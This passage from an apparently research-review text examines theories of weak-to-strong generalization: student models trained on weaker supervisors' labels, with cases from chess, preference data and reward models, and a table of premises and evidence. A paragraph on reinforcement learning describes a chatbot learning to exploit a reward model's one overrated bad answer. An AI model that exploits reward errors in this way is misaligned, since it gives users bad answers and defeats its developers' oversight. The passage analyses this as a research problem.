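A student is likely to learn more of its supervisor's errors when the supervisor is human. A language model pretrained on human writing has learned to predict what people say, including their mistakes, so its features can probably express those mistakes well. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference between humans and the small models they used as stand-ins. Their students had not been pretrained to imitate smaller models, which may have made the supervisors' errors unusually hard to copy and the gains unusually large. In the linear theory, human errors would fall mostly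 in the inherited part, and the same student would gain less from a human than from an equally inaccurate small model.

### Generated text and preferences

Most of the theorems apply to models that output a single number or a probability for each of a few classes. The chess experiment went slightly beyond this, because the student had to write out a move. The supervisor's label was its most likely move, without its confidence in that move. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, the reverse of the pattern on text classification. Some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

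Each puzzle still has one correct first move, so chess is closer to classification with many classes than to writing an essay. In longer text, the student's own earlier words become part of its input. A student trained on the supervisor's answers learns to continue the supervisor's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. The misfit theorem assumes that training and test inputs have the same distribution, which isn't the case here, so a low average loss on the supervisor's text doesn't guarantee good answers. The latent-concept theory is the main exception, since it covers models of generated text. Its results for direct training are negative, and Somerstep and colleagues say that methods with better guarantees are not yet practical for language models.

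Preference data are closer to the existing theory. A reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer 2 to answer 1 is the sigmoid of $r_2 - r_1$. With a linear head $\theta$ on fixed features $h$, this difference is $\theta^\top(h_2-h_1)$, which is linear in $\theta$. The misfit equality for logits can therefore apply to preferences, with the same reservation about which divergence it measures.

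Burns and colleagues nevertheless found their smallest gains on this task. The gains grew when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without the preference labels. This raised the performance gap recovered by about 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the best point according to true labels, the student recovered 30–40% of the gap. This suggests that the student's representation was part of the problem. However, some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have taught the student something its supervisor didn't know.

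A more accurate reward model also doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. Developers use the reward model to train a second model, by reinforcement learning, to give answers with high scores. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers with true scores between 0 and 1. A reward model scores 999 of them correctly and overrates one bad answer by 2 points. Its mean squared error is only 0.004, but a chatbot trained to maximize the score would learn to give the bad answer. The theorems limit the average error, not this kind of worst case. Burns and colleagues didn't study the reinforcement-learning step and list it as a question for future work.

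Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the kernel regime may describe reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. But their rewards came from automatic checks, whereas a reward model trained on weak labels would have errors that the chatbot could exploit.

### Premises and evidence

| Premise | Theories that need it | Evidence from full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Features stay fixed | Charikar and colleagues; Mulgund and Pabbaraju; Dong and colleagues; the linear-regression and random-feature models | Mixed. Approximately true for some short, prompted fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning, but clearly false for two heavily trained supervised models |
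| The student can represent the target | Charikar and colleagues' first theorem; Mulgund and Pabbaraju | False for linear probes on the final layer, which reached 72% compared with 82% for fine-tuning. More plausible when all the weights can change |
| Training finds the best fit in a class that excludes the supervisor | Charikar and colleagues and Mulgund and Pabbaraju, for a guaranteed positive gain | Mostly against. Large students can fit the weak labels, and their accuracy can fall as they do |
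| The student learns the target before the supervisor's errors | Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | Supported when the student is much larger than its supervisor |
| The student can't easily express the supervisor's errors | Dong and colleagues, for label noise; Somerstep and colleagues, for other concepts | Partly true. Larger students repeat fewer errors, but agreement remains high. Human errors may be easier to copy |
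| Outputs are numbers or a fixed set of classes | Nearly all, except the latent-concept theory | True for the text-classification tasks. Gains were less consistent on chess and small on preferences |
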